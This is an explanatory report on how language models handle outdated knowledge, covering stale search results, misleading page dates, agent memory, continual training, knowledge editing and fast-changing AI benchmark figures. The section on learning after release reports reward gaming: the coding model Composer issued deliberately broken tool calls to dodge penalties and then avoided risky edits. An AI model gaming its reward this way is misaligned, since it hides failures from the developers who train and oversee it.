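Often a search returns both current and outdated pages. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, built a large test of this situation by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. Software found sentences in which a fact had changed, and a language model wrote a question for each change, with the current and the outdated answer. The collection has 96,124 questions and a search engine that covers old and new versions of the articles. The researchers tested three models on 10,000 of the questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, an admission of ignorance 0 and a wrong answer −1, so

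score = share of correct answers − share of wrong answers

The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, scored 51.7%, followed by Llama-3.1-8B at 40.0% and Qwen-2.5-7B at 29.9%. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so 51.7% could mean 70% correct, 18.3% wrong and 11.7% unanswered. All three models did fairly well when the search returned only the current passage. Adding an outdated passage lowered performance by at least 20%, and in the worst case the score fell to −2.77%, meaning wrong answers outnumbered correct ones. This happened even though the prompt included the current date, the date each document was last modified and an instruction to prefer the newest information.

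When the search found nothing relevant, the models tended to respond that they didn't know. Finding only an outdated passage was worse, because the models then often gave a wrong answer confidently.

Ahmed and colleagues asked whether an outdated document can also mislead a model that already knows the current answer. They collected 317 reversals, in which an official source had withdrawn or replaced earlier guidance: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policy. They first asked each question without a document and kept only the ones the model answered correctly. Then they added one genuine but outdated document and asked again.

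When the prompt presented the document with only a neutral heading, a Qwen model dropped 37% of 51 correct answers and a Llama model dropped 30% of 53. These rates rose to 75% and 66% when the prompt also told the model to follow the document in case of conflict. With this instruction, the rate ranged from 17% to 91% across four open models and four subjects. It was highest in medicine and lowest in software, and larger models did no better overall. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 dropped 74 of 83 correct medical answers when given outdated documents.

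The higher rates partly measure how well models follow instructions, because a model that did exactly what the prompt asked counted as a failure. The 30% and 37% are a better guide to ordinary search, although they rest on about 50 questions each. But companies often tell models to answer from the supplied documents so that they won't make things up, which makes outdated documents more harmful.

The models followed current documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they could generally use what they read, but they had trouble telling which documents still applied. Some models identified a document as superseded or uncertain but still followed it in their answers.

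### Dates that mislead

A retrieved page can come with several dates, such as when someone last edited it and when the search tool collected it. Collecting an old page today doesn't make its contents newer. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models distinguish between these dates. For each of 595 Wikipedia pages, the researchers gave a model an older and a newer version, each labeled with its true revision time and an assigned collection date. They then swapped the two collection dates and changed nothing else. In this example from the study, the question is which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on July 16, 2025.

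| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Last revised | August 30, 2024 | July 8, 2025 |
| Collected, first arrangement | July 17, 2025 | July 16, 2025 |
| Collected, after the swap | July 16, 2025 | July 17, 2025 |

The right answer is the Boston Bruins in both arrangements. Yet across the 595 pages, the accuracy of five open models fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points when the older version had the collection date that matched the question. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. The models mostly switched to the outdated answer, as if the matching date showed that the older version was the relevant one. In a follow-up on 128 other pages, accuracy still fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points even with an instruction not to select by collection time.

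The effect nearly disappeared when both collection dates were months after the date in the question. But for questions about the present, a tool often returns pages it collected today or yesterday. It might fetch an old copy of a page today and also use a newer version it saved yesterday. When Oh and colleagues simulated this case on 497 pages, accuracy fell by 29.0 to 39.6 points.

Two leading commercial models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did far better. The swap changed their accuracy on the 128 pages by at most 2.3 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Reasoning may partly explain this, since turning it on reduced Qwen3.5-35B's loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points. But Nemotron-3-Nano, another open model, lost 51.8 points with reasoning on. The researchers invented most of the collection dates, so their results don't show how often such errors occur in practice. A service that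 uses a smaller model can still avoid the risk by leaving collection dates out of the prompt.

### An agent's own notes

Agents that work for the same user over a long time often save notes and search them later. These notes go out of date, and the agent may keep every version. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this problem with facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as a person's sports team or political office. A program stored a note whenever a fact changed, then searched for the current value of each of 468 facts. A common search method ranks notes by how similar their text is to the question. It put an outdated note first for 53% of the questions, because the old and new notes both name the right person.

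One remedy is to keep all the notes but move the newer of the two best matches to the top. Another is to overwrite the old note when a new version arrives. The table shows how often each method put a current note first, and how often two models then answered correctly from the top five notes.

| Method | Current note first | Qwen2.5-14B, no years shown | GLM-4.6, no years shown | Qwen2.5-14B, years shown | GLM-4.6, years shown |
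|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all, rank by similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Keep all, newer match first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Overwrite notes with similar text | 85.9% | 87.4% | 87.2% | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Overwrite notes with the same full name | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.4% | 97.9% | 97.0% |

Moving the newer note to the top doubled the success of the search but made Qwen's answers much worse. When Murshed reversed the order of the five notes, the same method improved Qwen's answers, which suggests that this model favors the version that comes last. In another comparison, two methods put the same note first for every question, but only one left old versions among the other four. Without years, Qwen was right 32.7% of the time with the old versions present and 98.3% without them. A developer who checks only whether the first note is current would miss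 this difference.

Overwriting works only if the program can tell that two notes describe the same fact. This is easy when every note gives a full name, but people often shorten "Marcelo Ebrard" to "Ebrard". When all later notes used such short forms, matching on the full name put a current note first in 16.9% of cases, down from 97.2%. Comparing the overall similarity of the notes did so in 51.3%. Matching similar spellings in both the notes and the question raised this to 83.1%, or 91.2% with a list of alternative names.

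Overwriting can also destroy information. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a language model edits or deletes old notes when a new one arrives. With GLM-4.6 making the decisions, ERASE put a current note first for 95.3% of 150 facts. With the smaller Qwen model, it also deleted notes about people and organizations that the new note didn't mention. For 13.3% of the facts, a search then found neither the old nor the new version.

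Putting the year on each note adds almost no overhead and kept accuracy above 91% with every method in the table. But the years have to be right, and the memory system has to return them with the notes. One product, Mem0, returned no dates of this kind. Another, Graphiti, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid, but its default search didn't use the marks. That search put a current note first in 34.7% of cases, compared with 83.3% when Murshed made it use them.

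### When dates settle a conflict and when they do not

One of Murshed's examples shows why years work so well in his test. Suppose an agent has two notes about the cyclist Peter Sagan. The 2021 note lists his team as Bora-Hansgrohe, and the 2022 note lists it as TotalEnergies. If a user asks in 2022 which team he rides for, the answer is TotalEnergies. A professional rider normally has one team at a time, and each note describes the year it was written, so the later note replaces the earlier one.

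Legal sources are harder to judge by date. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 Chevron decision, American courts generally deferred to federal agencies on how to read unclear statutes. The Court overruled Chevron in 2024, in a case called Loper Bright. Suppose a search in 2026 returns a news report on Loper Bright from June 2024 and a legal guide that presents Chevron as current law. The guide is wrong, but it has the later date, March 2025, because its publisher changed the layout that month.

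The decisive evidence is the news report's statement that the Court overruled Chevron. The decision's age isn't enough, since many rulings from 1984 still stand. If the search returns only the guide, the model can't tell from its date that anything is wrong. But if the user asks how a court would have decided a case in 2015, Chevron is the right rule to apply.

Ahmed and colleagues tested this harder kind of conflict with 50 of their reversals. They showed each model the same old document twice and changed only the date of the question, which fell either before or after the guidance was replaced. They measured

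gap = share of old answers while the guidance applied − share of old answers after its replacement

A perfect model would have a gap of 100%. With dates alone, the gaps were small. But when the prompt stated when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Large models can therefore apply an expiry date when given one. Old documents rarely include one, because their writers did not know when they would be replaced. Publishers of guidelines and laws could help by marking old versions as superseded and linking to the new ones.

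### Trusting documents or trusting the weights

A model that always follows documents will repeat outdated pages, mistakes and text planted to mislead it. If it always relies on its weights instead, it will deny the news, as ChatGPT did about Maduro, or treat accurate search results as fiction, as Gemini 3 Pro did. A general instruction to favor one over the other reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Ahmed and colleagues roughly doubled the harm from outdated documents by telling models to follow them, and telling models to be skeptical would presumably make them reject more true news.

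A better approach is to weigh how likely the reported change is against how hard the evidence would be to produce if the claim were false. Football clubs often change coaches, so a single page on the club's own site should be enough to override what the model learned in training. Presidents are rarely captured, so a single unknown website would be weak evidence that one had been. Reports from several news organizations with their own correspondents would be strong evidence, because they are unlikely to all be wrong or fake. Ten sites that copy the same article count as one source. A model can't apply this test if it doesn't search, and no search can find news that hasn't been published yet.

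### How much retrieval helps overall

How much retrieval improves answers depends heavily on what the search returns. At one extreme, the two models in Murshed's test answered 8.8% and 24.4% of the questions correctly from memory, but 97% to 98% with a clean set of notes in which the answer was almost always a single sentence near the top. At the other extreme, search made little difference on questions about current medical guidelines in TempoMed-Bench, where the models already knew most of the answers and had to find the rest in a large literature.

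A simple calculation shows when retrieval does more harm than good. Let u be the share of questions on which the weights are outdated, and s the share of searches that return an outdated document. Let g be the probability that a current document corrects an outdated answer, and h the probability that an outdated document overturns a correct one. Then

net gain = (1 − s) × u × g − s × (1 − u) × h

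The first term counts the answers that retrieval corrects, and the second counts the answers it spoils. The table uses 97% for g and the Qwen model's two results for h from Ahmed and colleagues. It shows how large s can become before the net gain falls to zero.

| Share of questions on which the weights are outdated | Limit with the document alone (h = 37%) | Limit with an instruction to follow it (h = 75%) |
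|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 24% |
| 5% | 12% | 6% |

These limits are rough because the calculation assumes one document per search and the same chance of an outdated document for every question. It also leaves out questions that the weights can't answer at all, where retrieval can help more. But it shows why results for an old model may not hold for a newer one. A model with fresher weights has fewer errors for a search to correct and more correct answers for an outdated page to overturn. If a company upgrades its model but leaves old pages in its database, retrieval that used to improve the answers could now make them worse.

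## Updating the model itself: retraining, continual training and knowledge editing

Retrieval works around outdated weights without changing them. A developer can also put new knowledge into the weights by training a new model from scratch, training the existing one further, or overwriting individual facts. Changing an existing model usually costs much less than replacing it, but it can damage knowledge that was still correct.

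### Retraining from scratch

Anthropic released models with newer training data three times between April and September 2026. OpenAI's stated cutoff moved forward at a similar pace, from the start of December 2025 for GPT-5.5 to February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol and April 30 for GPT-6 Astra. New models appear more often than new data. Going by Anthropic's support article and model pages, at least 15 models from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 share five training data dates between July 2025 and June 2026. These dates don't show whether Anthropic trained each model from scratch or continued from earlier weights.

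Retraining every week would cost far more and gain little. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) already describes full retraining as typically "prohibitively expensive" as a way of updating a model. The gain is limited because a new model's knowledge is already some months old at release. If users always switch to the newest version, then

average age of knowledge in use = delay from cutoff to release + ½ × time between releases

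With a delay of two months and a release every three months, the model's knowledge is 3.5 months old on average. Weekly releases would lower the average to 2.1 months, but the developer would have to pay for 13 times as many training runs. The real gain would be less than 1.4 months because the training data thinly covers the last weeks before each cutoff.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main downside of updating a deployed model is "loss of certification" rather than computing time. Between release and retirement, a model accumulates benchmark reports, security reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside approval. These all apply to one exact set of weights, so changing the weights puts them in doubt.

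### Continual pre-training

A cheaper option is to keep the existing weights and continue pre-training on recent text. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers first observed in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. A network spreads each fact over many weights, and each weight contributes to many facts. Training on new text adjusts the weights to reduce errors on that text, without measuring whether predictions about older material get worse. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old text with the new.

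In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested this with 114 monthly copies of the web from Common Crawl, dated May 2013 to July 2024. In their main experiments, they trained a model with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first month. They then trained it on another 330 billion tokens, divided equally among the other 113 months, or about 2.9 billion a month.

The researchers compared two replay rules. One gives every month seen so far an equal share of the training text, so only 1% of the text is new in the hundredth month. The other always reserves half for the current month. In some runs they also lowered the learning rate with each new month, so that each training step changed the weights less.

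For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, one roughly every two years, and always used the latest one available. The table shows how far each method's perplexity was above or below that of a model trained on all the months together. The percentages are converted from the study's differences in log-perplexity.

| Method | Text from earlier months | Text from the current month | Text from later months |
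|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| Equal share for every month | +0.1% | +4.5% | +17.8% |
| Half new, half old | +0.7% | +0.7% | +16.3% |
| Half new, half old, falling learning rate | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
| Retraining from scratch every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

Training only on new text gave the best results for the current month and the worst for earlier ones. Training on equal parts old and new text, with a falling learning rate, nearly matched the retrained models on old text and beat them on current text, partly because a retrained model could be almost two years old. This method used 440 billion tokens in total. The seven retrained models used 1.16 trillion, which took 2.6 times as much computation.

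That saving depends on how often the developer would otherwise retrain. Training just the last of the seven models took 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continual run. When a continually trained model and a retrained one had been trained on the same amount of text, the retrained one was better. A developer who needs a single up-to-date model therefore gains nothing from this method. One who updates every few months could save more than the study suggests.

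Replay also helped some subjects and harmed others. Going from no replay to equal shares lowered perplexity on older answers from a mathematics forum from 4.9% above the comparison model's to 2.5% below it. The same change raised perplexity on the current documentation for PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, from 0.2% below the comparison model's to 12.6% above it, because much of the replayed text was older than the library. Performance on Wikipedia facts from a given month often peaked only after training on web copies from years later, which fits the finding that web copies contain many old versions of Wikipedia articles.

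Li and colleagues measured these changes mostly through perplexity, because accuracy tests were too noisy for models of this size. They also tested only base models. After continuing pre-training, a developer has to turn the model into an assistant again.

### When a model holds on to the old answer

A model that forgets nothing has the opposite problem of keeping outdated facts, which *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) calls "catastrophic memorizing". The study updated Qwen3-8B with facts that had changed between four copies of Wikipedia, dated from November 20, 2025 to February 1, 2026, using 500 changed facts per update. It also tested the model on facts that had stayed the same throughout, to check whether the updates had damaged its other knowledge.

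One of the eight methods, self-distillation, trains the model on new material while pulling its outputs towards those of its previous version. This worked well when the model had to learn three unrelated skills in turn. It did badly with changed facts, and its F1 score on the stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, did best among the methods that change the weights, scoring 1.6 points above the original model on average. Its results on stable facts did not fall as those on changed facts rose.

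GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions and leaves its weights unchanged, scored highest on changed facts, but its score was only 0.24, so even the best method left most of the new facts unlearned. GEPA's score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 because the program that rewrote the instructions was rewarded only for changed facts. The study used one small model with reasoning turned off, so the ranking may not hold for larger models.

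### Marking text with its date

To help a model keep old and new answers apart, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) proposed, in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, putting the date each text was written in front of it during training. The model can then learn which minister held office in which year, so articles about a former minister no longer conflict with articles about her successor.

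Researchers tested training with dates on T5, an early Google model, using questions about nine kinds of Wikidata facts and asking each question once for every year in which the fact was valid. The model recalled these facts better than it did after training on more news without dates. Its confidence about future changes was also more realistic, and it needed less training to update with newly dated text.

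*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) lists later variants, in which models learn to predict a document's date or to fill in dates removed from the text. The dates in a text can differ from the date it was written, since a 2024 article may describe events in 1990.

*TiMoE* (2025) trains separate parts of the model, called experts, on text from different periods. When a question concerns 2018, the software switches off the experts trained on later text. On the study's own test, the best versions scored about 3% higher than ordinary models of similar size that received the date in the prompt, and gave fewer outdated or irrelevant answers. The model still has no information from after the period covered by its newest expert's training data.

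Unreliable page dates are an obstacle here, as they are for search. A developer who labels old pages with the day a crawler copied them may teach the model that their contents are current. Li and colleagues call date labels a promising addition to continual pre-training but have not tested them.

### Arithmetic on weights

Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, asked whether one could move a model to another period by adding and subtracting weights. They fine-tuned copies of T5 on text from single years and subtracted the original weights from each copy:

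time vector for year t = weights after fine-tuning on year t − original weights

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original model, 0.54 after training on text from 2015 and 0.52 after training on text from 2020. Its entries in the two time vectors are 0.04 and 0.02. Their average, 0.03, is added to the original weight to get 0.53 for a model of the years in between. The researchers did this for every weight at once.

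The method worked well for classifying politicians' tweets by party. Models trained on tweets from 2015 and 2020 had average F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.70 on the years in between. Averaging their time vectors raised the score to 0.78 without further training, compared with 0.83 for models trained on the same year they were tested on. The improvement was much smaller for news text.

A future year has no later vector to average with, so the researchers combined three vectors instead. To update a tweet classifier from 2015 to 2020, they took the classifier's 2015 vector, added the vector of a model trained on ordinary tweets from 2020, and subtracted the one for ordinary tweets from 2015. This saves the work of labeling new examples by party, but it still requires text from the target year, so it can't be used to make a model for next year.

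The gains for later years are also uncertain. The researchers tried 324 combinations of scaling factors and reported the best one for each target year, which probably makes the method look better than it would be in practice. Scaling up the old classifier's vector alone also helped on many tasks, even though this adds no information about the later period.

Averaging the vectors of all years also failed to produce a single model that worked well for every year. On the tweets, this average scored 0.61, compared with 0.79 for a model trained on all the data. These tasks mostly concern language and topics, so the results are weak evidence of whether the arithmetic could replace one office holder with another.

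### Overwriting a single fact

Knowledge editing changes chosen facts directly. Most current methods treat certain layers of the network as a lookup table, in which a "key" computed from the subject retrieves a "value" that influences the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, use the president of the United States as an example. An edit takes four steps:

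1. Locate the fact by measuring which parts of the network most influence the answer to "The president of the United States is". For models with 8 billion weights, the researchers edit layers 4 to 8.
2. Record the key, the list of numbers the network computes at the last token of the subject, here "States".
3. Search for a new value that makes the model produce the new president's name.
4. Change the layer's weights so that the key retrieves the new value, while other keys retrieve nearly the same values as before.

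The last step is a compromise. If W is the table of weights, Δ the change to it, k the key and v the new value, the method chooses the Δ that minimizes

λ₁ × ‖(W + Δ)k − v‖² + λ₂ × ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

The first term measures how far the model still is from the new answer. The second measures the damage to a sample of other keys K₀ and their values V₀. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them.

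A simple example shows why some damage to other facts is hard to avoid. Let W be the pair of numbers (3, 1) and let one fact have the key (1, 0), so that its retrieved value is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. An editor can raise this value to 5 by changing W to (5, 1). But another fact may have the key (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with the first. As a side effect, the edit changes that fact's value from 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 to 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8.

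### Consequences that do not follow

People who learn that a country has a new prime minister also expect the prime minister's spouse to be a different person, but editing the first fact in a model does not automatically update the second. For example, an editor might change a model's answer for the British prime minister from Rishi Sunak to Keir Starmer, who succeeded him in July 2024. The table gives hypothetical examples of what could then go wrong.

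| Question, as of July 2024 | Correct answer after the change | Answer the edited model may give |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the British prime minister? | Keir Starmer | Keir Starmer |
| Which party does the prime minister belong to? | Labour | Conservative |
| Who is the prime minister's spouse? | Victoria Starmer | Akshata Murty |
| What office does Keir Starmer hold? | Prime minister | Leader of the opposition |
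| Is Rishi Sunak the prime minister? | No | Yes |

The edit attaches Starmer's name to a key computed from the country. The last two questions start from a person's name, and the edit did not change what the model retrieves for those names. The question about the spouse requires two steps, from the office to Starmer and from him to his wife. The model may skip the first step if its training text often called Akshata Murty the prime minister's wife. A half-updated model can be more misleading than an outdated one, because a user who checks only the prime minister's name will conclude that the model is current.

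Even rewording a question can bring back the old answer. After 1,000 edits with the method of Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer to 98.8% of the exact prompts in the CounterFact test set, but to only 54.4% of paraphrases.

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) presents each new fact in a background story and trains the model on questions that require several steps of reasoning from it. The stories helped in every setting tested. When Qwen3 was updated in five batches, its performance on the earlier batches declined only modestly, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not fall. The method needs a story and training questions for each change, so it loses some of the speed and simplicity that make editing attractive.

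### Thousands of edits in a row

The world keeps changing, so an edited model needs more edits later. Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits one at a time. On Llama-3-8B, two established methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, broke down within about 2,000 edits, and the model lost much of its general language ability. Computing all 10,000 edits together caused neither problem.

The difference comes from how the changes to the weights add up. MEMIT calculates each edit without regard to earlier ones, and in the worst case the total change grows in proportion to the number of edits, t. AlphaEdit takes earlier keys into account, which limits the growth to a factor of 1 + ln t. At 10,000 edits, these factors are 10,000 and about 10. Liu and colleagues derived a rule that gives the same weights after each edit as making all the edits so far at once, and its limit does not grow with t.

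The table shows the results of their rule on Qwen3-8B, using CounterFact and a second test set, ZsRE. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 1,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer to the edited prompt | 98.8 | 91.3 | 94.8 | 90.9 |
| New answer to a paraphrase | 54.4 | 49.0 | 89.1 | 84.5 |
| Original answer to an unrelated prompt | 11.3 | 8.8 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
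| MMLU | 72.5 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 70.5 |

The model did not collapse, but it kept its original answer to few of the unrelated prompts. Most of that loss was already present after 1,000 edits. The published results don't include the unedited model's score on the same prompts, so it is unclear how much of the loss the edits caused. The results still show that a steady MMLU score doesn't establish that an edit left other facts unchanged.

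Other recent methods also work over long sequences of edits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* that a model's general abilities depend heavily on a few dominant patterns in its weights, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. Protecting these patterns preserved much more of the model's ability through as many as 20,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) also reached 20,000 edits by choosing different layers for different facts, while older methods often lost early edits or produced garbled text.

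Long sequences of edits to mostly separate facts may be easier to handle than real news, which often changes many facts about one subject. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested several edits to the same subject. Its method scored 67.3% overall on Llama-3.1-8B after 20 consecutive edits and 59.2% after 40. Vietnam's reform replaced 10,035 wards in one day, about as many changes as Liu and colleagues tested in their whole sequence, and many of the changes concerned the same provinces.

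### Learning after release

Some models already keep learning while people use them, but they mostly learn how to behave. The clearest example is Composer, a model that Cursor, the maker of an AI coding program, trains on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations, converts signs of approval or dissatisfaction into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the result. It then releases the new version unless it is noticeably worse.

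In a comparison test with users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These figures, which come from the company itself, show that a deployed model can be updated several times a day, but not that the method keeps its factual knowledge current. A user's reaction may teach a model that its code was unhelpful, but it rarely contains new facts about the world, such as the name of a new minister.

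Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding a penalty. Later it avoided risky edits by asking users for clarification. Cursor noticed the decline in edits and changed the reward.

Google's Hope is a research prototype in which some parts change quickly and others slowly, so that new information doesn't have to overwrite everything at once. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* reports that Hope outperformed a standard network on tests of language and common sense. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said the results did not resolve the problem of forgetting.

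Public statements have gone further than these demonstrations. Transformer quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in August 2025 that the company had "some evidence" that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Neither statement came with a system that outsiders could test. In November 2026, Anthropic still listed a fixed cutoff of June 2026 for all four of its current models. The company may have made progress internally, but its customers do not yet have a model whose factual knowledge updates itself.

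### Testing a model that keeps changing

Further training can unintentionally remove safety behavior as well as facts. *SafeAnchor* (2026) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score fell 47.8 points, from about 91, after ordinary fine-tuning on several specialist subjects in turn. Mixing safety examples into the training kept the score at 64.8, and the study's own method, which protects the weights most important for safety, kept it at 85.2.

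*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a model that keeps learning could also become unsafe because malicious users feed it harmful material. A safety test before release would not detect this. *In-Cell Learning* proposes a way for a model to keep learning while its released file stays the same, but the model would still need new tests, because earlier results no longer describe its behavior if what it has learned changes its answers.

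*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing each accepted update in the exact configuration that people will use, including its memory and tools, with tests that are independent of the scores used to choose the update. Otherwise, a model like Composer could learn to score well without improving.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a gradual decline. Suppose every update lowers a safety score by 0.1 points, too little to distinguish from noise. At one update every five hours, the score would fall by 10 points in three weeks. A developer can detect this by also comparing each version with the last one that went through a full safety review.

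## What happens to outdated knowledge when change speeds up

Every way of updating a model leaves some delay between an event and the model's knowledge of it. This delay matters more for subjects that change quickly. A model that is a year out of date has missed little about Roman history, but it may recommend AI systems that people no longer use.

### How many facts go out of date

Suppose the facts in some subject change independently and at random, each r times a year on average. If A is the model's knowledge age in years (the time from its effective cutoff to the moment of use), then

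share outdated = 1 − e^(−rA)

With r = 0.1, a typical fact changes once every ten years. After a year and a half, about 14% of the facts (1 − e^(−0.15)) are out of date.

Now suppose the rate itself doubles every year, starting from r₀ at the cutoff. Adding up the rising rate over the period gives

share outdated = 1 − e^(−r₀ × (2^A − 1) / ln 2)

With r₀ = 0.1 and the same age of a year and a half, the share is about 23%. The increase is modest because the rate has had little time to rise. The effect is larger for later models, which start from a higher rate. The last column of the table shows how recent a model's knowledge would have to be to keep the share at 14%.

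| Model's cutoff | Rate at the cutoff | Share outdated at 18 months | Age at which 14% is outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 0.1 | 23% | 12 months |
| Year 1 | 0.2 | 41% | 7 months |
| Year 2 | 0.4 | 65% | 4 months |

Claude Opus 5 reached users two months after its cutoff. A model released that quickly in year 2 would pass the limit after only two more months in service.

### How far off an outdated number is

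The share of outdated facts doesn't show how wrong each answer is, which matters for quantities that grow. If a quantity doubles every d months and the knowledge age A is also in months, an outdated figure is too low by a factor of

2^(A/d)

The best-known estimates of d for AI come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It gives people and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that relates an agent's success rate to the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

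In January, METR (2026) published its Time Horizon 1.1 estimates, with doubling times of 196 days for the whole series since 2019 (which it rounds to seven months), 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are close to four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, gives four months for the chart before its latest update. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) gives 3.6 months for the updated chart.

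The table shows the factor by which an outdated figure would be too low. The first row uses the age of Claude Opus 5's knowledge in early November 2026, and the last row uses the age of Claude Opus 4.6's.

| Knowledge age | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 17 |
| 17 months | 5.4 | 19 | 56 |

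The 89-day column is the least certain. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could say only that the model's horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact.

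Uncertainty about the horizons matters less here, because the factor depends only on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A change of up to 10% would put the factor after a year between 6.6 and 10, instead of at 8. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR's more skilled participants had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the doubling time could be different.

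METR has since added much longer tasks, in an update published on November 20 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal, who cites The Information, GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week. In January, METR had put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 7.5-fold, or nearly three doublings, between models released a little over nine months apart. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

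### Half a year of ARC-AGI-3

Scores on a new test can change even faster. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's revised April paper put the best launch score at 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6.

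Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, when the record was 1.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*), and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on September 3 (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Opus 5's training data ends in May, so it cannot have contained an official score above 1.5%, about a twentieth of what the model itself scored.

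A rise from 0.50% to 62.7% does not mean that models became 125 times better at the games. For each level a model completes,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that needs ten times as many actions as a person scores 1%, and one that needs 1.26 times as many scores 63%. On that level, an eightfold gain in efficiency raises the score 63-fold. A percentage also can't keep doubling. At the average pace from March to September, Astra's successors would have passed 100% before the end of September.

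Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness (the software that manages a model's memory and tools). ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. Its Provider Adapter harness lets a model use features its developer built for it. For Astra, those features preserve its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that the model was the same both times. Someone who compared the launch score with 99.9% would mistake a difference between harnesses for progress.

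But the lower score may understate what a model can do in practice. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness had held back GPT-5.6 Sol.

It is less clear how far these gains carry over to other tasks. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model on similar puzzles, since the format was public by then. An adviser that updated only its ARC-AGI-3 figure could therefore go from underrating AI to overrating it.

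### What even a perfect search would miss

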